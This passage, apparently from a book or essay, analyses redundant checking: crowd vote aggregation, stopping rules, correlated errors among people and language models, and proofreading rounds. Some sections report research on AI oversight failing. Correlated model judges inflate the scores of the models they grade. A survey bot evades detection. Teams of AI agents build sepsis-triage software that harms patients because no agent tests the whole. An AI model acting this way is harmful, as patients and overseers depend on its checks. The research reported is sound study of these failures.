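If all the checkers are equally reliable, they get equal weights, and a weighted vote is the same as a majority vote. Weighting helps when reliability varies a lot and each person does enough items to reveal it. Karger and colleagues find that their method has a threshold of (ℓ − 1)(r − 1)q² > 1, where ℓ is the number of answers per item and r is the number of items each checker does. With five answers per item and q = 0.16, each person has to do at least 11 items. Below the threshold, each further round of updating made their results worse, and the requester could do no better than a plain majority vote. They saw similar behavior in other methods, including EM.

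In practice, weighting needed somewhat more answers per item to do better than the theory predicted. In a simulation with 1,000 items and q = 0.3, the predicted threshold was 4.3 answers per item, and weighting began to do better at five. The researchers also asked 28 people on Mechanical Turk which of two colors was closer to a third, for 50 sets of colors. They estimated q at about 0.175, which put the predicted threshold near five answers per item, but weighting began to do better only at around eight.

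Simple majority voting holds up well, probably because many requesters buy only three or five answers per item. In *BUOCA*, Sameki, Lai and colleagues (2019) chose it for their system, citing a 2013 benchmark by Sheshadri and Lease that found it "surprisingly competitive" with more sophisticated methods. They also had no reliability records for their workers. A requester has good reason to estimate weights when the crowd includes many guessers who each do dozens of items, but probably not after screening the workers or when each worker gives only a handful of answers.

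### Spending more on harder items

Karger and colleagues prove that, in their model, a program makes no gain in order of magnitude by watching the answers come in and sending the next checker to the items still in doubt. Against the worst crowd with a given q, the number of answers per item still has to grow as (1/q) × ln(1/ε). All the items in the model are equally hard, and each checker does one batch and leaves. The program can choose the next checker's items but not the checker, so it can't send the doubtful items to someone who has already proved reliable.

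With some crowds, deciding who checks what as answers arrive can greatly reduce errors, as Karger and colleagues show with the mixed crowd of perfect checkers and coin-tossers. Suppose there are 10,000 items. The program gives the first 100 to one arriving checker after another until two people return identical answers to all 100, then accepts those answers and moves on to the next 100. Two coin-tossers would match on every item with probability 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, so a match almost certainly comes from two perfect checkers. At q = 0.16 and 20 answers per item, the error rate by their formula is below one in a million, whereas no scheme that fixes the assignments in advance could get below about 1.5 percent. But the method would work with few real crowds, because hardly anyone transcribes 100 smudged words without a mistake.

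Differences between items offer a bigger opportunity. *Achieving Budget-optimality with Adaptive Schemes in Crowdsourcing* (Khetan and Oh, 2016) describes each yes-or-no item by s, the share of perfectly careful checkers who would answer yes. The item's clarity is (2s − 1)², which is 1 if they would all agree and 1/4 if they would split 75 to 25. The number of answers an item needs is inversely proportional to its clarity.

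If a third of the items have a clarity of 1, a third 1/4 and a third 1/16, they need answers in the ratio 1 to 4 to 16. A requester who buys the same number for every item has to buy 16 units for each to bring down the error rate on the hardest ones. One who could match the number to the item would buy 7 units on average. Khetan and Oh simulated 1,800 such items with a crowd in which 30 percent of workers were perfect and the rest guessed. Getting the error rate down to 0.2 percent took 360 answers per item when every item got the same number, and an average of 180 with their adaptive scheme, fairly close to the predicted 157.5. When three quarters of the items were perfectly clear, the adaptive scheme was predicted to need only about a fifth as many answers, and the simulation results roughly matched.

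The scheme works in rounds. The requester buys a few answers for every item, settles the items whose weighted vote is decisive and sends the rest to larger panels in later rounds. To set the thresholds, the requester has to know roughly how good the crowd is and how difficulty varies across items. Khetan and Oh also define the right answer as the one that most of the crowd would give, which rules out items that most checkers get wrong. If 60 percent of people read a smudged "hear" as "bear," the scheme would treat "bear" as the right answer to an unclear item, and the requester would buy more votes until the weighted vote was decisive.

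Sameki and colleagues try to predict an item's difficulty before buying most of the answers. Their system starts with a pilot in which seven workers and some experts label every item. The share of workers who match the experts gives an estimate of p for each item. The system then assigns one vote to every item and adds votes two at a time, always where the binomial formula gives the largest gain in accuracy. An item with p below one half never gets a second vote. The researchers then train a classifier to predict from the item itself whether it needs one, three, five or seven workers.

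They tested it on tweets about Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump from the night of a 2016 presidential debate. Workers marked the attitude toward the candidate as positive, neutral or negative. The classifier used the words and possible signs of sarcasm, such as quotation marks and capital letters. The results for 1,000 tweets the classifier had not seen were as follows.

| Workers per tweet | Answers bought | Accuracy (%) |
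|---|---|---|
| Three | 3,000 | 72 |
| Five | 5,000 | 78 |
| Seven | 7,000 | 80 |
| Chosen by the classifier | 3,561 | 77 |

Sameki and colleagues report a saving of 49 percent compared with using seven workers per tweet, with a loss of three percentage points in accuracy. Compared with five workers, the saving is 29 percent and the loss is one point. Without the classifier, the same 3,561 answers could be spread by assigning five workers to a random 28 percent of the tweets and three to the rest. That would yield an accuracy of about 74 percent, so the classifier's predictions add roughly three points. However, training the classifier required seven answers for each of 4,000 tweets, which cost $1,400 at five cents apiece, plus the experts' time. That expense makes sense for a large job, such as labeling all of the nearly 130,000 tweets the researchers collected during the debate.

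### Asking until one answer leads

A simpler way to give hard items more answers is to keep asking until one answer leads the other by k votes. reCAPTCHA used a similar running tally to settle its scanned words. This method requires neither a pilot nor a record of who is reliable. Boyarskaya and Ipeirotis (2021) derive exact formulas for its accuracy and cost in *Full Characterization of Adaptively Strong Majority Voting in Crowdsourcing*. They say practitioners use the rule widely but set k by rule of thumb.

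Each right vote multiplies the odds of the right answer by p/(1 − p), and each wrong vote divides them by the same factor, so opposing votes cancel out. Only the lead matters, as in the earlier formula for a majority with a known lead. Because this rule always stops at a lead of k, its accuracy is

P(right) = 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

If each vote has a p = 0.7 chance of being right and voting stops when one answer leads by k = 5 votes, the right answer wins 98.6 percent of the time. Each vote raises the right answer's lead by 2p − 1 on average, which is 0.4 here. The final lead is 5 in 98.6 percent of cases and −5 in the rest, so it averages 4.86. Voting therefore takes an average of 4.86/0.4, or about 12.1 votes.

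| Lead required | Right at p = 0.7 (%) | Average votes | Closest fixed panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 84.5 | 3.4 | 5 votes (83.7%) |
| 3 | 92.7 | 6.4 | 11 votes (92.2%) |
| 4 | 96.7 | 9.3 | 19 votes (96.7%) |
| 5 | 98.6 | 12.1 | 27 votes (98.6%) |

A fixed panel needs 27 votes to be as accurate as voting until one answer leads by five, which takes fewer than half as many votes on average. This saving is consistent with Karger and colleagues' theorem, which rules out slower growth in cost but not a cost that is lower by half.

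A fixed panel can also stop early, so the comparison is a little unfair to it. Once 14 of 27 voters agree, the other votes cannot change the result, and at p = 0.7 that happens after about 20 votes on average. *From Discovery to Decision* (Li and Li, 2026) tested this kind of early stopping on language models answering the same question up to 16 times. It saved 28 to 30 percent of the calls without changing any final answer. A lead rule saves more, but it sets no upper limit on the number of votes. With k = 5 and p = 0.7, that number has a standard deviation of about 7.4, so some items take 25 or more votes. The program also has to wait for each vote before deciding whether to buy another, while the members of a fixed panel can all work at once.

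The rule adjusts the number of votes to the difficulty of the item. With k = 5, it takes 5.6 votes on average when checkers are 95 percent accurate and 23 when they are 55 percent accurate. Even with the extra votes, the harder item comes out right only 73 percent of the time. When checkers are only 40 percent accurate, the rule takes 19 votes on average and gives the wrong answer 88 percent of the time.

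Boyarskaya and Ipeirotis also use their formulas to compare the value of groups of checkers. With checkers at p = 0.9, a lead of two gives 98.8 percent accuracy after an average of 2.4 votes. Checkers with p = 0.7 need a lead of five and an average of 12.1 votes to reach about the same accuracy. A requester could therefore pay the better checkers nearly five times as much per vote without spending more in total.

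### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, applied a lead rule to the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, where a single wrong answer would ruin the whole solution. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. In earlier experiments, a language model asked for the whole sequence went wrong within a few hundred moves at most.

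Meyerson and colleagues made each move a separate item. A fresh call to a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, received the general strategy, the positions of the disks and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new positions. The program repeated the call until one reply was three votes ahead of every other, and the full run contained no errors. At roughly the model's error rate, one in 1,000 moves, a single attempt at each move would produce about 1,050 errors. The chance of an entirely correct solution would be only about 35 percent with a lead of two votes, but 99.9 percent with a lead of three.

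Reliability on this scale was cheap because the error rate per vote was so low. Most moves needed only the minimum of three votes, though one took 18 rounds. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. At one error in 1,000 votes, raising the lead from three to four would be enough for a task a thousand times longer and would increase the cost per step by about a third.

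The calculation assumes independent errors, but the model's errors were not entirely independent. With independent errors, the first two replies would both have been wrong on at most one or two moves. The actual number was much higher when the program accepted very long replies and repaired badly formatted ones. Discarding such replies and asking again removed many of these double errors, and Meyerson and colleagues think this may have been critical to the result. The task also suited voting unusually well because it had three features that a long legal drafting task would lack: the prompt supplied the correct strategy, every move had exactly one right answer, and the program could count identical replies.

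### A second label or a new item

A requester who is collecting labels to train a classifier does not need every label to be right. A wrong label does limited harm, and the money for a second opinion could buy a new example instead. Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis studied this choice in 2008, and Ipeirotis, Provost and colleagues extended the work in *Repeated Labeling Using Multiple Noisy Labelers* (2010). They took eight standard data sets with known labels, flipped some of the labels at random to imitate workers of a given accuracy, trained a classifier on the result, and measured how well it did on clean data.

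On a mushroom data set, with workers at p = 0.6 and 100 examples, buying more labels for the same examples improved the classifier more than buying new examples did. With workers at p = 0.8 and only 50 examples, new examples helped more. At p = 0.8, a few extra votes make the labels nearly perfect, and after that only more examples can improve the classifier. In general, relabeling is worthwhile when labels are poor and there are already enough examples that a few more would add little.

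This comparison counted only the cost of labels, but somebody also has to take the photograph or prepare the record. If that costs three times as much as a label, one example with five labels costs the same as two examples with one label each. At p = 0.6, the majority label is right 68 percent of the time and a single label 60 percent. Ipeirotis and colleagues found that five labels per example gave the better classifier on seven of the eight data sets and tied on the other. The advantage of labeling an example several times grows with the cost of preparing it.

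A requester who decides to relabel still has to choose which items to start with. In an experiment by Ipeirotis and colleagues, choosing the items with the most evenly divided votes did worse in the long run than spreading the labels evenly. If each vote is correct with probability p = 0.6, the answer to an item with 600 yes votes and 400 no votes is practically certain, while an item with three yes votes out of three has a 23 percent chance of being wrong. A program that goes by the split keeps buying votes for the same few divided items and never returns to the unanimous mistakes.

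A measure that takes the number of votes into account worked better. It starts from the assumption that every possible share of yes votes in the wider crowd is equally likely, then uses the votes so far to calculate the chance that most of the crowd would disagree with the current majority. This chance is 31 percent after a vote of 2 to 1, 6 percent after 3 to 0, and less than one in a billion after 600 to 400. Collecting the next labels for the items with the highest chance produced substantially better labels than spreading them evenly across all items.

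### Items without one right answer

A tweet reading "Well, he certainly gave us a night to remember" may be meant as praise, mockery or both. Sameki and colleagues cite a 2009 study in which five workers labeled short pieces of political writing as positive, negative or neutral, with an agreement rate of only 47 percent. Some of the disagreement was surely due to carelessness, but careful readers can also disagree about ambiguous text.

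In *Truth Is a Lie* (2015), Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty list seven "myths" about human annotation, including the belief that each item has one correct interpretation. They argue that disagreement is often informative. It may point to a careless worker, but it may also show that a sentence is vague or that the available categories do not fit it. A majority vote discards that information, and so does a method like Dawid and Skene's, which assumes one true answer and counts every departure from it as an error.

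The stopping rules in this section work badly for such items. If readers are evenly divided, a requester who waits for a lead of five votes will buy 25 votes on average, more than for any item that has an answer, and chance will decide which side wins. A requester who wants to know how divided readers are should buy a fixed number of answers and report the split. If the true split is 60 to 40, the standard error of the estimate is 10 percentage points with 24 answers and 5 with 96.

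Some systems deliberately look for disagreement. Sameki and colleagues describe a 2017 system by Gurari and Grauman that predicts whether people will agree on the answer to a question about a picture. It collects up to five answers to each of the questions most likely to divide people and one answer to each of the others.

A classifier can also learn from how the votes split. Ipeirotis and colleagues trained classifiers on a separate copy of each item for every label it received, weighted by the votes for that label, instead of on the majority label alone. This produced better classifiers on all eight data sets with workers at p = 0.6, but made no difference at p = 0.8. The experiments created disagreement by flipping correct labels at random, so the gain came from recording how uncertain each label was. Real differences of opinion among readers may help a classifier more or less, depending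 on whether it is meant to predict what most people would say or how much they would disagree.

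## When checkers make the same mistakes

The typists who both read the faded "hear" as "bear" made the same mistake for the same reason, and a third typist would probably have made it too. In most of the arithmetic so far, however, we assumed that two checkers make the same mistake only by chance.

### How many independent checkers a group is worth

Correlation, r, measures how much more often two checkers fail together than chance would predict. If both have accuracy p, and b is the share of items that both get wrong, then

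r = (b − (1 − p)²) / (p(1 − p))

The correlation between two checkers' errors, r, is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the checkers always fail on the same items. Suppose each checker is right 80 percent of the time. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on 4 percent of items. If both are wrong on 7.2 percent, r is 0.2, and when one checker is wrong, the other has a 36 percent chance of being wrong too, rather than 20 percent.

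A formula from survey sampling turns this into an effective number of checkers. Averaging the votes of n independent checkers divides the variance of a single vote by n. If every pair of checkers has correlation r, the average of their n votes varies as much as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent votes. The table gives this effective number for three values of r.

| Checkers | r = 0.05 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.4 |
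|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.7 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 4.2 | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| 9 | 6.4 | 3.5 | 2.1 |
| 25 | 11.4 | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| Upper limit | 20 | 5 | 2.5 |

At r = 0.2, five checkers count as 2.8, and no number of them counts as more than 1/r, or five.

The accuracy of a majority also depends on how the errors overlap. For three checkers with p = 0.8 and r = 0.2, the majority is wrong on 7.2 percent of items if the third checker fails whenever any two do, and on 21.6 percent if the third is always right when two fail. By comparison, a majority of three independent checkers is wrong on 10.4 percent, and one checker alone on 20 percent. The effective number is therefore more useful for comparing similar panels than for predicting an error rate.

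In the earlier mixture, where 80 percent of items had p = 0.8 and the rest had p = 0.4, r is about 0.13 because everyone does worse on the hard items. That alone keeps the effective number below eight.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* tested nine language models from seven developers on judging how one sentence related to another. The average correlation between the models was 0.39, which made them equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. Adding more similar models could not raise that number above about 2.6. The models' majority vote was right on 72.0 percent of items, and the best single model was right on 71.8 percent. In a simulation, judges with the same individual error patterns but independent votes reached about 94 percent. Weighting the real votes by Dawid and Skene's method lowered accuracy to 70.7 percent. That method infers reliability from agreement, so judges who share mistakes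 can raise one another's weights.

People did better by the same measure. Guneet Kohli, who ran the study, estimated that ten people would count as 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges, depending on the data set, which implies an r of roughly 0.08 to 0.16. But Kohli simulated the panels of ten by drawing labels from a pool of 100 people per item, and treated that pool's majority label as the right answer. A mistake that most people shared would have counted as correct, so the estimate of independent judges is probably too high.

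### Items that mislead everyone

A simpler model assumes that some items mislead every checker and that errors on all the others are independent. If m is the share of misleading items and P(n) is the accuracy of an n-person majority on the rest, the overall error rate is

m + (1 − m)(1 − P(n))

Suppose every checker gets the same 5 percent of items wrong and is 80 percent accurate on the rest. A single checker is wrong on 24 percent of all items, a majority of three on 14.9 percent, a majority of eleven on 6.1 percent, and a majority of 21 on 5.1 percent. More checks of the same kind cannot lower the error rate below 5 percent, a limit called the error floor.

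Under this model, unanimity can be a bad sign. With two possible answers, a unanimous verdict is wrong 14 percent of the time when it comes from five of these checkers and 38 percent of the time when it comes from eleven. Eleven people who are each 80 percent accurate rarely all agree on an ordinary item, so a large share of their unanimous verdicts comes from misleading items.

In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), 37 language models all failed the same 160 questions in a multiple-choice test of more than 12,000, so no vote among them could have had an error rate below about 1.3 percent. Each of these questions had nine wrong answers. If the models had chosen among them at random, about 23 percent would have picked the most popular one. The actual share ranged fairly evenly from about 23 to 100 percent. Where the models disagreed, a requester could at least have seen that something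 was wrong. Newer models would probably miss fewer of these questions, and the answer key may have been wrong for some of the 160.

Votes alone don't show how many errors will remain however many people vote. Gold questions can, but only if someone established their answers in a different way. If three people like the checkers chose the gold answers by looking at the same smudged scan, the answer key may contain the mistakes it is supposed to detect.

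### The same method

In July 1834, the science writer Dionysius Lardner warned in the Edinburgh Review that having two or more people separately calculate each number in the tables used by astronomers and navigators did not guarantee a correct result. His article promoted Charles Babbage's calculating machines, and according to *Automatic Computation*, a history of Babbage's work, Babbage supplied most of the technical material. Gaspard de Prony, who directed a huge French project to compute tables in the 1790s, had often received the same wrong number from three or more people working separately. In another case, two people calculated the same wrong position for a star, and the supervisor who checked their work missed the error. The astronomer Francis Baily suspected a mistake, but when he recalculated the position, he at first got the same wrong answer.

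Lardner's examples also suggest why checkers make the same mistakes. A comparison of two independently calculated sets of logarithms revealed 19 errors in one of them, 18 of which came from carrying a digit wrongly from one column to the next. If errors are concentrated in a few difficult steps, people who follow the same procedure will sometimes make mistakes at the same step. Agreement between tables was even weaker evidence of accuracy when publishers copied from one another. Thirteen sets of tables published in London between 1633 and 1822 contained the same six errors, which almost certainly came from a Dutch work of 1628.

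Software engineers later hoped to get independent errors by having separate teams write the same program. In this approach, called N-version programming, the versions run side by side and the system accepts the majority's output. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a direct test of whether the errors are independent. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from a specification that an earlier experiment had helped to debug, and were told not to discuss the project. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran all 27 on a million more.

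Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 percent of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, when independent failures would have produced about 126. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

Some of the shared faults came from gaps in the programmers' knowledge. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not with a computer's limited precision. More than one programmer checked whether three points lie on a straight line by testing for an angle of zero, forgetting that 180 degrees also makes a straight line. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification for these faults, and the shared failures occurred in programs from both universities. The most experienced real-time programmer also made several of the shared mistakes.

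Voting would still have prevented most failures. From the published counts, an average program failed on about 700 of the million tests. In a randomly chosen group of three, two or more would have failed together on about 37 tests, 19 times fewer than for a single program. If failures had been independent, that number would have been about one. A majority of all 27 programs would never have been wrong, since no more than eight failed on the same test. Knight and Leveson concluded only that theory overstates the reliability of such systems, and they cautioned that the result might not extend to other programs. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) mentions later work by Hatton, who also did not find independence but found that multiple versions may still be useful.

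Language models make it easy to produce extra versions of a program. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) examines programs that twelve models wrote for 224 contest-style problems in five programming languages. A vote among five programs raised the average share of fully correct solutions from 88 to 91 percent, which was 44 percent of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from the same model, voting achieved less than 30 percent of the possible gain. Changing the model mattered much more than changing the programming language or the wording of the request. When the researchers read the code, they found that programs that failed on different tests often had the same underlying fault.

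### The same tool

Crowd workers who never communicate can still paste their answers from the same language model. In the 2023 study of Mechanical Turk mentioned earlier, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 33 to 46 percent of workers used a language model to summarize medical abstracts. Chatbots are good at summarizing, so the share may have been lower for other tasks.

Suppose that 46 percent of the workers on a yes-or-no task paste the answer of the same model, the rest answer independently, and both the model and the independent workers are right 90 percent of the time. Gold questions would show nothing unusual, because every worker is 90 percent accurate. If all workers answered independently, a majority of three would be wrong on 2.8 percent of items, but with pasting it is wrong on 6.0 percent. Adding more votes lowers the error rate to about 5.3 percent, but adding still more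 slowly raises it toward 10 percent. The rate rises because when the model is wrong, 46 percent of workers copy its error and a tenth of the rest make their own, so just over half of all votes are wrong.

Nobody knows how common this is now. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built a program that answers surveys by itself, coherently enough to pass for a person and evade detection. Requesters may therefore be unable to spot automated answers, but the study doesn't show how many they get. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that Westwood and two later papers overstate the case and confuse several different risks. One of these critics works for Prolific, which sells access to survey respondents, and another used to advise the company.

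Using several different models reduces this problem less than one might hope. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. This rate is c from the earlier discussion of open answers. It differs from r, which measures whether the models fail on the same items.

| Test collection | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer (%) | Expected from random choice (%) |
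|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60 | 33 |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42 | 13 |

Models from the same company, or with the same underlying design, agreed on wrong answers more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after the researchers accounted for those similarities. One pair from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) used a different measure and also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

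Shared mistakes distort the results when one model grades another. Kim and colleagues used strong models as judges, with their answers as the answer key, and found that weaker models appeared more accurate than they were, because a wrong answer counted as right if the judge had given the same one. The effect was often larger for models from the judge's own company. Models more accurate than the judge lost points for correct answers to questions the judge had got wrong. Requesters who use a model as a checker should therefore measure its error rate on work from the particular model it will check.

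### The same instructions

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems used to test AI models. Each problem describes a fault in real software, and hidden tests check whether the model's repair works. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that 93 developers screened 1,699 candidate problems for vague descriptions and for tests that would reject valid repairs. Three developers judged each problem separately, using the same written criteria. OpenAI discarded any problem in which even one of them reported a serious flaw, which eliminated 68.3 percent of the candidates. The research institute Epoch AI cited the triple review as its main reason for estimating that only 5 to 10 percent of the remaining problems were flawed.

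OpenAI's audit *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) covered 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because the company's o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every flaw they reported. They found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of the audited problems. That rate doesn't apply to the whole set, because a good model would keep failing problems with unfair tests, which made those problems more likely to be audited. Even if the other 362 problems are all sound, about 82 of the 500, or 16 percent, have serious flaws.

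The most common flaw was a test that accepted only one implementation. In one problem, the tests required a function named "get_annotation," which the description never mentioned, so a working fix that used any other name failed.

All three original reviewers had passed these problems. They may have shared a blind spot, or each may have missed many flaws independently, and OpenAI's figures are consistent with both explanations. If every problem they rejected was really flawed, the reviewers together missed about 7 percent of the flawed ones, as would three independent reviewers who each missed about 41 percent. A shared cause is plausible, though, because all three judged the tests by reading them. An overly strict test can look reasonable beside the fix its author had in mind, and the problem becomes obvious only when someone solves the task another way. The 2026 reviewers had the advantage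 of knowing where a capable model had repeatedly failed.

### Relying on the next checker

Checkers may also take less care because they know someone else will look. Suppose one careful checker catches 90 percent of errors. Two such checkers, working independently, would miss only 1 percent. But if each relaxes and catches only 65 percent, the pair would miss 12 percent, more than the 10 percent that one careful checker would miss. Adding the second checker reduces errors only if each person still catches more than 68 percent.

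Hospitals often require two nurses to check a medicine before a patient receives it. In a 2021 study in BMJ Quality & Safety, Westbrook and colleagues watched nurses give 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of the doses, but only 1 percent of those were checked independently. For more than 92 percent, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second. The researchers found no significant link between double-checking and errors among these doses, but so few went unchecked that a difference was hard to detect. A 2020 review by Koyama and colleagues also found too little evidence to say whether two checks prevent more errors than one.

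Teams of AI agents can have a similar problem. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked agents to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost per patient below $1,000, but it was impossible to do both. In some runs, a single agent did the whole job. In others, a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents running on the same model.

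With Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, the team's software detected sepsis cases at a rate about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. Missing more cases also saved money, so the team was making a different tradeoff as well as mistakes. The researchers treated the single agent's choice as the target because it showed what the model would do when responsible for the whole result.

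Adding reviewers didn't reliably close the gap. The researchers tried giving each coder a separate reviewer, having coders review one another, and having the manager review everyone, each with and without instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety didn't work reliably either. The most reliable single change was naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to edit any part of the program. This worked even better when the manager also wrote a safety specification.

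Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to leave a problem to others who could also handle it. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software, notice that it harmed patients and try to fix it. Averaged over the models, the share of cases caught was 24 percentage points higher for single agents than for teams. The difference fell to 4 points once the researchers accounted for whether any agent had done these things.

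The explanation had less support in a second task, recommending news articles, where those behaviors consistently accounted for part of the gap in only one of the five models. All five were Claude models, and one, Sonnet 4.6, also classified the agents' behavior. The experiment also differs from three people checking one sentence, because each coder was responsible for only part of the program. A requester who assigns reviewers to every part may still have nobody checking the whole.

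### Making checks less alike

Blind checking, in which the second checker can't see the first one's verdict, prevents copying and makes it harder to defer to a colleague. It is also easy to set up, since the program only has to hide a field on the screen. But it doesn't help when both checkers misread the same smudge, and it doesn't stop people from being less careful when they know a second check will follow. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, students who worked separately still made some of the same mistakes.

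Using a different method can catch errors that blind repetition misses. Lardner observed that separate calculations are a stronger check when they use different methods. For the faded "hear," one person could type the word from the scan while another looked up the sentence in a different edition. If each method fails on 5 percent of items, and the failures are unrelated, both fail on only 0.25 percent. The requester still has to settle disagreements, but at least knows where they are. OpenAI's audit also combined methods, with human reviewers using a model's repeated attempts to decide where to look.

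Mixing different kinds of checker helps if they make different mistakes. Suppose the correlation is 0.4 between checkers of the same kind and 0.1 between checkers of different kinds. Six checkers of one kind then count as 2.0 independent checkers, while three of each kind count as 2.9. Using language models from different developers may not add enough variety. In Kohli's experiment, two models from the same developer had an average correlation of about 0.44, against 0.39 for models from different developers, and the three most similar pairs each combined models from different developers. Keeping only the best model from each developer lowered the effective number from 2.2 to 1.9. Mixing people and models may work better, since human and machine editors catch somewhat different errors, but Kohli left the value of such panels an open question.

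A requester can test whether two checkers make the same mistakes by planting errors in the work and recording which ones each checker misses. Airport scanners similarly insert fake weapon images into X-rays of real bags. Suppose two checkers each miss 20 of 100 planted errors. If their misses are unrelated, about four errors should get past both. If twelve do, the correlation r is 0.5, and the two count as only 1.3 checkers. Knowing that any item could be a test may also keep checkers attentive. But requesters can plant only the kinds of error they think of, and they have to remove every planted error before using the work.

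Without planted errors, the overlap between two checkers can be misleading. If each finds 40 errors in a book and 32 of them are the same, the usual estimate of the total is 40 × 40 / 32 = 50. They have found 48 different errors between them, so about two should remain. If the book contains ten more errors that both checkers miss, their lists and the estimate stay the same.

### Two people for one face

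Article 14(5) of the European Union's AI Act depends on this kind of independence. It covers high-risk systems for remote biometric identification, such as software that compares a face on a security camera with a database. Before anyone acts on a match, at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The rule does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

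The requirement does not apply yet. The Act's high-risk rules were due to take effect in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed moving them to December 2027 (Biometric Update, *EU publishes Digital Omnibus leaving AI Act future uncertain*). The amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed the dates, according to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*. *EU Digital Omnibus*, by the identity-verification company Joinble, puts the delay at 16 months for the category that includes biometric identification, which also leads to December 2027.

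Suppose two people check each match, and each would wrongly confirm 20 percent of false matches. If their errors are independent, both will confirm 4 percent of false matches, but if the correlation r between their errors is 0.5, both will confirm 12 percent. A fairly high correlation is likely, because software that searches a million faces returns the one that looks most like the person on camera. When that match is wrong, it is usually a lookalike, which tends to mislead people too. Requiring both people to agree also rejects more true matches. If each person rejects 10 percent of them and their errors are independent, together they reject 19 percent.

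Two people could verify a face match separately but see the same pair of photographs and the same hint, the software's confidence score. The second check would be more informative if the second person had to pick the face on camera out of several similar faces without knowing which one the software had chosen. The operator could also plant false matches in the queue and count how many both people confirm.

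## Correcting the same text again and again

Separate verification depends on the second checker not seeing the first one's verdict. In serial checking, each checker starts from the previous one's version, so the checks are not separate. Each checker can also add new mistakes, which limits how error-free the text can get.

### Why the errors don't run out

Suppose a page has 20 errors. Each checker removes 60 percent of the errors on the page but introduces one new one, perhaps by hitting the wrong key or by "correcting" an old spelling that was right. If the page has E errors before a round, the checker removes a share d of them and adds i new ones, the number left afterwards is

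(1 − d)E + i

| Round | Errors before | Removed | Added | Errors after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 12 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 9 | 5.4 | 1 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 4.6 | 2.8 | 1 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 1 | 1.7 |

The count stops falling when a round adds as many errors as it removes, which happens when dE = i. The error floor is therefore i/d, or about 1.7 errors here, and it doesn't depend on the starting number. A page with only one error would get worse, with an average of 1.4 errors after one more round.

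This error floor comes from the new mistakes checkers make, so it would exist even if every error were easy to see. The floor in the last section came from items that mislead every checker. More careful checkers would lower this one. If each checker removed 80 percent of the errors instead of 60, the floor would fall from 1.7 to 1.25 errors per page. If each still removed 60 percent but added a new error only on every second page, it would fall to 0.8.

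Checkers keep making changes even after the error count reaches its floor. Each round then makes two changes on average, correcting one error and introducing another. A round with no changes is also weak evidence that the page is correct. If changes fall at random, about one round in seven will leave the page untouched, and about half of those untouched pages will still contain an error.

### Ten rounds on one book

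*Confidence in Page Algorithm*, a wiki page by members of Distributed Proofreaders, describes an attempt to find such a floor in practice. Distributed Proofreaders is a volunteer project that prepares scanned books for the free online library Project Gutenberg. Software converts the scans to text, and volunteers correct the text against the page images in up to three rounds. Beginners can work in the first round, P1, but volunteers must qualify for P2 and P3. In a sample of 284 books from January 2008, P1 volunteers changed about 3 percent of the words in the median book, P2 volunteers 0.4 percent and P3 volunteers 0.16 percent.

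The volunteers sent some books through P1 repeatedly to see whether the changes would ever stop. Distributed Proofreaders' *Confidence in Page Perpetual P1* sets out a plan of ten rounds per book and lists eight books. The first was the science-fiction novel *The Planet Strappers*. The table shows how many words the volunteers changed in each round, and a stricter count of corrections that excludes most changes to dashes, ellipses and hyphens. The stricter figures are tentative from the fourth round on.

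| Round | Words altered per 10,000 | Corrections, stricter count | Of these, misprints in the printed book |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 205 | – |
| 2 | 130 | 55 | – |
| 3 | 49 | 8 | – |
| 4 | 11 | 8 | 3 |
| 5 | 16 | 4 | 3 |
| 6 | 29 | 2 | 2 |
| 7 | 60 | 4 | 3 |
| 8 | 76 | 7 | 5 |
| 9 | 16 | 8 | 7 |
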